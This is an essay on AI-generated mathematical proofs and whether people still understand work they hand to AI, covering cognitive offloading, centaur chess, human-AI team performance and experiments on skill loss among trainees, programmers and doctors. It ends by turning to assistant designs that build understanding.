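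Better writing by AI systems would help, but perhaps less than one might expect. Tao complains that they tend to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. He also worries about prose that is too smooth. Human authors who struggled with a step often leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao also wants authors to describe their false starts. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and presumably recorded many false starts. A selection of the instructive ones might help mathematicians more than a more polished paper would.

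Mathematicians can understand a new proof much sooner when the result is smaller and somebody sets out to explain it. In an earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study and validate the argument, and they wrote a concise note for other experts.

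Tao's case for the later stages rests partly on a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston. Thurston thought mathematicians should measure success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and denied that they are trying to meet a quota of theorems. Klowden and Tao add that understanding makes a proof more robust. If readers know the strategy and which steps matter most, they can often repair an error, whereas one wrong sign can ruin a long calculation that nobody understands. This is less important for a proof that Lean has already verified, but anyone adapting it to a different equation still has to know what each part is for.

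### Unread and unreadable proofs

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had published a declaration in response, according to Gamburd. His own essay is an angry defence of understanding. He argues that for three centuries mathematicians could make a statement certain only by showing someone why it was true, whereas a Lean certificate makes it certain without showing anyone why. He compares accepting such a certificate to accepting a religious truth on the authority of a church.

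Mathematicians already rely on thousands of theorems that they haven't checked themselves. Gamburd compares this trust to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could ask to see the proof and follow it. On this view, a proof that nobody has read yet is tolerable. He worries instead about a proof so alien or tangled that nobody could understand it in a lifetime.

Length alone doesn't show which kind a proof is. Gamburd mentions a computer proof by William McCune about defining a group, a type of mathematical object, with a single axiom. It has only thirty lines, but no two consecutive lines make sense to a reader. A very long proof may contain a lot of padding. Alpöge said that his Lean code plainly includes large amounts of rubbish. He also described a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but later said the figure was a joke. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist in London,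 expects that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version in under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, a summary of a WIRED article. That would still be enormous, but a team could divide it up and explain the parts to one another.

As far as anyone can tell, the only obstacle to understanding the two 2026 proofs is that nobody has read them yet. The Navier–Stokes proof looks especially promising for readers because some of them will have a head start. Gamburd traces its strategy to years of work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built similar solutions for simpler equations with pencil and paper, and people who know that work will find the strategy familiar.

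Gamburd expects unreadable proofs to follow soon. When developers train AI systems on mathematics, they can reward any proof that the checker accepts, whether or not a person could understand it. This is a good reason to expect unreadable proofs from systems trained only this way. Developers could also reward proofs that people manage to explain afterwards, but collecting human explanations is much slower and more expensive than running the checker.

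Gamburd's essay describes the AlphaZero Test, which the number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed as a test of whether a machine could do mathematics without human ideas. It is named after the program that mastered chess by playing against itself. An AI system would have to decide whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true, with no access to outside data or existing theory. The conjecture, which limits the size of the numbers in a certain sequence, is fairly easy to state, but the known proof relies on a great deal of abstract theory. Sarnak predicts that the machine would fail, because mathematicians need theories to reach such results as well as to explain them. If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians may have to rethink what mathematics is.

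Neither of the 2026 proofs passes this test, because OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Alpöge and Claude built on Stepanov's work. This is only limited comfort to people who care about understanding, since a machine can start from theories that mathematicians understand and still produce a proof that they don't.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has suggested a test based on the mathematics that AI produces. In August he surveyed AI's successes and observed that most were counterexamples, which machines had found by drawing on wide knowledge and trying approaches that people would dismiss. He would be more impressed by theorems whose methods are new and surprising but seem natural with hindsight. Only people who have digested a proof can judge whether it meets this test, and according to Gamburd, nobody had yet tried this with OpenAI's 166 pages.

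## Deciding which mental work to hand over

Mathematicians handed arithmetic to calculators decades before they handed any proofs to machines, and mathematics seems unharmed. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for reducing mental effort by passing part of a task to something outside the head. Writing a shopping list is a simple example, and asking an AI assistant to draft a contract is a more ambitious one.

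Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert gave the standard account of offloading in 2016. Margondai, Rader and colleagues explain in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that offloading helps people do better at the task in front of them but makes them less able to remember or do the offloaded part unaided. People also often decide when to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities.

The trade-off is often a good one. Someone who can't recite her shopping list loses nothing if she has the list with her at the shop. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's skills, also concludes that offloading isn't harmful in itself.

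Calculators are the best-studied case. Two meta-analyses combined the results of 79 and 54 studies of calculators in classrooms. Both found that calculators tended to improve students' calculation and problem-solving rather than erode them. But the first, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, found that heavy use seemed to hold back average pupils in the fourth grade, aged nine or ten. In the second, by Aimee Ellington in 2003, the gains were clearest when students could also use calculators in the test.

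The evidence that search engines damage memory is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and her colleagues reported that people remember less of what they read if they expect to be able to look it up later, which journalists called the "Google effect". Parts of the study have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in a project that repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. That project didn't refute the claim about memory, because it tested only whether hard questions make people think of computers. Even if the claim is true, forgetting facts that are easy to look up may be a sensible use of memory.

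### Tasks that are also practice

Satellite navigation has a worse record. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people who habitually used it had poorer spatial memory, which also declined faster over the next three years. The follow-up included only 13 people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits a distinction drawn by the mathematical biologist David Krakauer and summarised in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019). Complementary artifacts are tools that people can learn to use in their heads. Skilled abacus users, for example, can do sums by picturing the beads. Competitive artifacts, such as satellite navigation, improve people's performance during use but leave them worse at the task without the tool.

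The Institute also puts calculators in the competitive group, because they don't improve mental arithmetic. This seems to conflict with the classroom studies, but the pupils in those studies generally kept learning to calculate by hand, whereas a driver who follows spoken directions usually gets no other practice at finding the way. A designer therefore can't predict a tool's effect from the tool alone, because the effect depends partly on what users continue to do without it.

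Riva and colleagues make a more useful distinction for deciding what to hand over, between offloading a task and offloading the practice that builds a skill. Whether a job counts as practice depends on who is doing it. A solicitor who has read two thousand leases learns little by summarising one more, but her trainee is still learning what leases contain and which clauses cause trouble. If an AI assistant writes the summaries for both of them, the solicitor saves an hour, but the trainee may never acquire the skill. Riva and colleagues report that some researchers call this "never-skilling", to distinguish it from losing a skill one already had.

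Generative AI might do more damage than calculators did, because it can also take over composing an argument, while earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. They also distinguish two abilities that people call "judgement". One is knowing what you want, which offloading has no obvious way to erode. The other is telling whether a piece of work is any good, which probably needs practice. The trainee could know exactly what kind of lease her client wants and still miss the clause that rules it out.

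### The operator who gets the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the most serious version of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Her operators, like the ones Licklider described, do whatever engineers couldn't automate. Bainbridge pointed out that they get the hardest cases but no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. They also have to watch the machine in case it fails, which people do badly over long periods.

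Suppose an accounts clerk used to process fifty invoices a day, and an AI system now handles all but the one it is least confident about. She used to learn what each supplier normally charged by processing the ordinary invoices. Now she has to decide whether a strange invoice is fraudulent without seeing the ordinary ones.

According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A test of manual flying alone could miss this decline.

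A more reliable AI system can make the person supervising it less careful. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters who had a high-quality AI system read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose system was deliberately imperfect. In a study of mammograms, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Accuracy fell even among the more experienced radiologists, though by less.

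Margondai and colleagues recommend that people regularly practice without the machine, as pilots do. The clerk could process every invoice herself one morning a week. That would take up some of the time the system saves, so her employer needs to decide whether keeping her able to handle the hard cases is worth that time.

### Chess players and their engines

People have played chess in partnership with machines for long enough to show what happens as the machines improve. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program during the game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

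At first, chess teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, could beat engines playing alone. In 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. But two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who had engines of their own. In a passage reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) counts eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs consistently took first place, even though engines were already stronger than any human player.

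The human partner mostly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes a comparison of ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments that also suggests the human often contributed something other than chess judgement. Once players had strong engines, their own chess ability predicted their results less well, and skill at choosing and configuring engines mattered more. The amateurs may have understood their computers better than the grandmasters did, despite knowing less about chess.

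Understanding chess could still win games in correspondence play, where players have days to choose a move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives an example from his own games. The engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the extra pawn would be worthless, because his opponent could set up a blockade and draw. He chose a different move, which led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

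That advantage has almost disappeared. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with a margin of twelve. Strong events now sometimes end with every game drawn. In one game of his final, Edwards manoeuvred for dozens of moves to force his opponent's pawns forward, but the game was still a draw. He thinks this kind of manoeuvring may be the main way left for people to outplay engines.

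A run of draws suggests that the players can rarely add enough to win. It doesn't prove that they add nothing, because a perfectly played game may be a draw whoever plays it. Marginal Revolution reports that engines in freestyle chess became so strong that it made no sense for a person to choose between them. When new kinds of engine made the choice worthwhile again, a program made it instead of a person.

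Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this decline. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that had learned by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½, Maia averaged 0.40 a game against a third program, and a Leela of similar strength averaged 0.35. The pair scored up to 0.50 with a strong chess engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained only to learn which partner to trust in which positions. With stronger versions of Leela and stronger opponents, the advantage of pairing shrank, until the pair scored no higher than Leela alone under either manager.

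However, a third manager, the "oracle", continued to gain from Maia's moves even when Leela was much stronger, though only in a small number of important positions. It found these moves by playing out both options against an exact copy of the opponent, which nobody can do in a real game. Similarly, a person working with a much stronger machine may occasionally be right but can't tell when, and overruling the machine will usually make things worse.

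avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years. A commenter objected that chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, unlike most human work. Gwern replied that people who had used centaur chess to predict a future of partnership should then have been equally cautious. Both are right about this. Chess shows that a partnership can expire, but ten years is a poor guide to how long one will last in medicine or law, where people still have to decide what counts as winning.

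### When a pair does better than either partner

Researchers have also measured joint performance in many other kinds of work. The largest early synthesis was Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It made two comparisons, which Ciancarini and Pareschi write as formulas:

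Human augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

Synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}

Here *P* is performance, *H* is the human and *A* is the AI system. The first formula compares the pair with the person alone, and the second compares the pair with whichever of the two performs better alone. "Human augmentation" in this sense does not measure understanding, because a person who copies a good AI system's answers also scores well.

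On average, the pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average pair ahead of about 74 per cent of unaided people. But the pairs did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Someone who cared only about the result would usually have done better to use just the stronger partner.

It mattered a lot which partner was stronger. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both partners, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI system was better alone, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI system for both. These are the percentages of correct answers:

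| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| **Identifying birds** | 81 | 73 | 90 |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. People who can spot fake reviews barely better than chance can't tell when the machine is wrong, so they override it at the wrong times. If this is right, a person's understanding affects the result mainly by helping them decide when to disagree with the machine.

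Pairing people with AI reduced performance on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. It seemed to improve performance on tasks that involved creating things such as text or images, though there were too few results on these to be sure. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance.

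Later evidence on whether pairs fall short of the better partner depends partly on which studies one counts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss against the better partner when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found across 420 newer papers, all on generative AI, that pairs beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI system had different parts of the job.

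AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI system working alone, so the finding about the better partner comes from a small share of the results. The link with dividing up the work is also only a correlation. Still, it is sensible for a designer to give the machine whole parts of a job that it does better, and to avoid making a person redo its decisions just to have a human involved.

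### When is it worth understanding the work?

Suppose an analyst uses an AI system to prepare reports. She can work through each report until she understands it, or hand over the whole job and skim the result. The numbers here are invented. Handing over the whole job saves 20 minutes a report, and an error that nobody catches wastes 40 hours. She catches 80 per cent of errors in reports she understands and 20 per cent in those she doesn't.

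Let *p* be the share of reports in which the system makes an error. The average loss per report from uncaught errors is:

With understanding: 0.2 × *p* × 40 = 8*p* hours

Without understanding: 0.8 × *p* × 40 = 32*p* hours

Understanding therefore prevents a loss of 24*p* hours per report and takes 20 minutes, or a third of an hour. The two are equal when 24*p* = 1/3, so the break-even error rate is 1 in 72, or about 1.4 per cent.

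| The system's error rate | Average loss that understanding prevents | What saves more time |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 72 minutes a report | Working through the report |
| **1.4%** | 20 minutes a report | No difference |
| **0.1%** | 1.4 minutes a report | Handing it over |

As the system becomes more reliable, the practical case for understanding its work gets weaker. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the analyst would spend 20 minutes to prevent an average loss of less than two minutes. Higher stakes only delay this. If an uncaught error led to a loss of 4,000 hours instead of 40, the break-even error rate would be 1 in 7,200, and a good enough system could get below that.

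The catch rates may change along with the error rate. If the analyst becomes complacent, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, she might catch only 40 per cent of errors even when she works through a report. The break-even error rate would then rise to about 4.2 per cent, so working through reports to understand them would be worthwhile only with a much less reliable system. A separate program that caught most errors would further weaken the case for doing so.

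Other things the calculation leaves out favour understanding. An average error rate can hide a few dangerous cases. Suppose the system is perfect on ordinary reports but gets 10 per cent of unusual ones wrong, and 1 report in 20 is unusual. The average error rate is 0.5 per cent, so by the calculation she should hand over everything. But on an unusual report, understanding prevents an average loss of 144 minutes. If she can recognise the unusual reports, she should work through them herself and hand over the rest.

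The calculation also treats every report separately. Spending 20 minutes on one may make the next easier to understand, and the 80 per cent catch rate may hold only for someone who stays in practice. After a year of skimming, she might need an hour to understand what used to take her 20 minutes. Nobody has good figures for how quickly this happens, if it does. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of how people and AI might change each other, says that existing studies find short-term differences but don't establish a lasting decline after the AI is gone.

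The calculation also leaves out the work of deciding what the reports are for, and any value that understanding has apart from preventing errors. It assumes that the analyst knows her own catch rates, which hardly anyone does. Margondai and colleagues suggest an easy way to measure them, which is to plant known errors in the system's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Her employer could do this for the reports she works through and the ones she skims, and replace the invented 80 and 20 per cent with the measured rates.

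## Testing whether the person still understands

To learn how months of using an AI system have affected people's understanding, and whether they would notice a change, an evaluator needs to measure how well they do with the system, how well they do afterwards on a test without it, and how well they think they understand. Planting errors in the system's output shows only how many of them a reviewer catches.

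Suppose a law firm wants to know what an AI assistant does to trainees who are learning to summarise leases. It picks half of them at random to work with the assistant for a month, while the rest summarise the same leases without it. Every trainee then predicts their score on a test with new leases, and takes the test without the assistant. These results are invented:

| | Accuracy while working | Predicted test score | Actual test score |
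|---|---|---|---|
| **With the assistant** | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| **Without it** | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A partner who saw only the accuracy figures would buy the assistant for everyone. The test scores show that the trainees who used it learned less, and their predictions show that they don't realise this. If they had predicted 50 per cent, they would at least know to ask a colleague for help. The firm needs the accuracy figures as well as the test scores, because it might accept some loss of skill in return for more accurate summaries, especially if its lawyers will always have the assistant.

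The trainees have to make their predictions before the test, because taking it will show them what they don't know.

### A fair comparison

The comparison group should do the same work for the same length of time, with whatever help people had before the tool arrived. Comparing each trainee with her own earlier score isn't enough, because nearly everyone improves with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Those who never used AI almost doubled their speed in under an hour, from 2.0 correctly placed objects a minute to 3.9. People who could easily get help from an AI system also got faster, but by less, so the help would have looked harmless without a comparison group.

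The evaluator also has to make sure that the comparison group works without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had difficulty with this in their study of programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin eventually recruited from another platform and checked screen recordings.

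An immediate test can also mislead. People may still have the answers in mind, or they may do badly because they are annoyed at losing the tool. Riva and colleagues point out that performance during practice is a poor guide to learning, because conditions that help people do well at the time can reduce how much they later remember and apply. The reverse also happens. So the firm should test its trainees again after several weeks.

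The later test should include a transfer problem, which requires the same idea in a new setting. A trainee who has summarised only office leases could get a farm lease. The changed cases in the codeine questions have the same purpose.

### What happened when researchers removed the assistant

In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, 52 programmers learned Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks. Everyone could search the web, and a random half could also use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. They all then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, work out what pieces of code did, and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio.

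The programmers with the assistant scored about 50 per cent on average, and those without it scored about 67 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without the assistant did better than about 77 per cent of those who had it. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, though everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

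The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. Programmers without the assistant had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that fixing these errors taught people how Trio works. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

They also watched the screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

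| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it** | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| **Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone** | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| **Had the assistant write everything** | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
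| **Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding** | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| **Had the assistant fix or check their code again and again** | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

An employer looking at the finished programs could not have distinguished the people who scored 86 per cent from those who scored 39 per cent, because the assistant wrote the code for both. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the two top scorers may have been curious people who would have learned Trio well anyway. Two of the three better approaches only matched the 67 per cent average of people without AI.

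Of the 52 participants, 48 had been coding for at least four years, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. They were new to Trio, so the results are also relevant to experienced people learning something new.

An earlier trial by Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Riva and colleagues, nearly 1,000 high-school students took part. Students who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot got practice grades 48 per cent higher than students without one, but did 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints rather than solutions avoided most of the loss. Today's models are far better at mathematics, but that makes it easier for students to get a correct answer without practising.

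In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also studied whether people kept trying. In their first experiment, some participants could use GPT-5 while solving 12 fraction problems, and could get a correct solution by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve or skip. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the comparison group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

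This comparison was flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions at all. But in the AI group, such people could pass by copying the assistant's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions, and would have done worse on the final problems even if using the assistant had done them no harm.

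The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before any of them could use AI. Among the 585 people left after exclusions, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 against 77 per cent). The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Among the 168 people left after exclusions, the AI group answered 76 per cent correctly and skipped 8 per cent, while the others answered 89 per cent correctly and skipped 1 per cent.

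There is good evidence that people solved fewer problems straight after losing the assistant, but less evidence that they became quicker to give up. They were paid the same however well they did, so someone irritated at losing a convenient assistant might skip three fraction problems and be back to normal the next day. Liu and colleagues say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. These groups had similar scores before the experiment, but as in the Trio study, they chose their own approach.

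The logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues split 124 participants into three groups. One group had no AI. People in the other two could ask an AI to reveal the correct place of one object at a time. Each request deducted a small part of a point, and the deduction was larger in one group than in the other. The group with the smaller deduction improved less than the group without AI, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the final test without AI, the three groups were about equally accurate, though the group with the smaller deduction took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group that had never had AI. One reason for the weak result may be that 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

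Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests they made didn't. This is only a correlation. Their results also show how assisted performance can mislead an employer. They used everyone's scores from the middle phase, when some people had AI, to predict the final unaided scores. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who hadn't.

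### Gains and null results

Other experiments have found that people learn as much with AI, or more. In a proctored experiment by Contractor and Reyes, which Riva and colleagues describe, undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Those who could use ordinary AI products scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 61 per cent of the students who learned without it. The benefit lasted at least a week, and was larger for students who asked the AI to explain things than for those who asked it to write for them.

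The students here were doing something different from those in the school trial, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Someone who knows nothing about a topic needs explanations, and a chatbot is good at giving them. Students practising algebra have usually heard the explanation already and need to work through problems, which a chatbot makes easy to avoid. No experiment has tested this account directly.

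Riva and colleagues also describe a trial with 194 physics students, who learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. This is a demanding comparison because the alternative to the tutor was good teaching rather than working alone. In another experiment, with 117 university students, ChatGPT improved their essays but made no significant difference to what they learned or could apply elsewhere.

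Two software studies, with 15 and 21 participants, also found little difference in comprehension between people who worked with AI and people who didn't. Studies this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Evidence from ordinary work is also encouraging. When an AI assistant for 5,172 customer-support agents went down, the agents kept part of the productivity they had gained from it. Employers could make more use of outages as tests of unaided work, since nobody has to organise them.

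### How well people know code they didn't write

The Trio quiz tested whether programmers had learned something they could use again. An employer may also want to know whether they understand the program they have just produced. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. For a third, they only read the task description.

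Oertel and colleagues then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. The researchers had hidden the study's real purpose until then so that people wouldn't examine their code more carefully than usual.

| | Code they wrote alone | Code they produced with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted errors found** | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| **Average time spent looking** | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

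In this design, participants serve as their own comparison group, so a few unusually good programmers can't distort the results. Using the chatbot cut the average time to write a program from about 25 minutes to under 15. People then spent half a minute longer looking for errors and missed slightly more of them, a loss that hardly matters for a small program.

The gap may be wider for larger programs, as several participants expected. One admitted to having stopped checking as soon as the tests passed: "That's a problem for my future self." Coding agents may also widen the gap, since they leave people with less to do. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment by Nishant Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website. Those who used an agent were much worse than those who used a chatbot at recalling what was in their own code and saying what it was for.

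Finding planted errors is one of the four kinds of question that can test understanding, but here it partly tested memory. Participants said they found 59 per cent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent in the code they had produced with AI. Memory would help less if they had to predict how the program would behave after a change in the rules it was meant to follow.

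### Experienced professionals

People can also lose a skill they already have. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Several centres had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths on the screen, and Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without it. According to Riva and colleagues, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the system was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations after they began using it routinely.

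That drop is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the AI system caused it. This was an observational study, so the researchers didn't decide who would use AI. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who went without AI over the same months, so nobody knows whether their detection rate would have fallen too. If clinics introduced such a system one at a time, in random order, researchers could compare doctors who had been using it with doctors who were still waiting for it.

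Still, the finding deserves to be taken seriously, because it comes from doctors working with real patients, and few randomised experiments on professionals last long enough to detect a slow decline. It measures a skill rather than the ability to explain, but that skill is what matters to the patient, as it is with the experts who spot tumours in X-rays.

Riva and colleagues describe a three-month randomised experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and juniors showed no gain on average, so a firm that measured only assisted work would have wrongly concluded that its juniors were learning the most. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognise and adopt what was good in the AI's drafts.

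### Why people misjudge what they understand

People often think they understand things, such as helicopters and bicycles, when they don't, so asking them whether they understand is much easier than testing them but less reliable. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who can use a zip and see its parts easily mistakes this for knowing how it works.

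An AI assistant could strengthen the illusion of understanding by keeping a clear explanation on the screen, because following each sentence feels a lot like being able to produce the explanation. Another danger, Liu and colleagues suggest, is that people who rarely work alone never find out what they are capable of.

Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett extended this worry to science in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024). They argue that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand the world better than they do. A biologist with accurate predictions of protein shapes might feel she understands how proteins fold. Scientists might also think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Or they might believe a tool is neutral when its output reflects viewpoints from its data and its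 makers.

The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. Testing the biologist without AI could catch only part of the problem. It would reveal that she can't explain protein folding, but she could explain everything in her field and still not notice which questions its researchers had stopped asking.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found that people also misjudge how long tasks take with AI. The study used 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Of the 1,237 participants, some predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with GPT-4o. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but people underestimated the time needed with AI by almost a minute.

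On one logic task, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer, mostly because they had to make sense of a long-winded answer. Across all the tasks, people who used AI reported less effort. Yu and colleagues think that people may confuse saving effort with saving time. The experiment didn't measure understanding, but it suggests that judging a tool by how easy the work felt can mislead people. Effort is often part of learning, so people might also misjudge how much they have learned when the work feels easy.

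Self-reports can still be informative. In the study by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their understanding of a program more highly tended to find its errors faster. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had AI correctly reported learning less than the others. Some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. In both studies, people were judging how well they knew a specific piece of work they had just finished, which is probably easier than judging their understanding of a whole subject.

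An evaluator can make self-reports more useful by asking for a prediction that the test can check. "How many of these ten questions could you answer without the assistant?" is better than "Do you feel you understand this?" Asking people to attempt an explanation first should also help, because this made Rozenblit and Keil's participants more realistic about how much they understood.

### What the experiments can't yet show

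Most of these experiments tested people within about an hour of when they first saw the task. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and the trial with patent lawyers lasted three months. Nobody has published a randomised experiment that follows people's understanding for years, although skills in law, medicine or programming take years to build and might take as long to fade.

Many participants were also new to the material, and few of the tests required much explanation. Solving another fraction problem shows that someone can carry out a procedure, but not that they know why it works.

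The AI systems in these studies are also out of date. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all have more capable successors, and many people now hand whole projects to agents instead of asking a chatbot one question at a time. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chatbots do, because agents require less thought from the user. But stronger models can also give better explanations to people who ask for them, so newer systems may widen the gap in understanding between those people and the ones who don't ask.

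The long experiment that would settle these questions will be hard to run, because few people would agree to work without AI for five years as a comparison group. Employers could partly answer them by testing staff before introducing a tool, introducing it to teams in random order, and giving everyone a new unaided test each year. The most useful time to start is before the first team gets the tool, because there will be no comparison group once every team has it.

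## Designing AI assistants that build the user's understanding

If a firm's tests show that its trainees are learning less, it can redesign its AI assistant instead of withdrawing it. In the earlier experiments, people who used AI for hints or explanations tended to do better on unaided tests than people who took finished answers. Designers have therefore looked for ways to get more people to use AI for hints and explanations.

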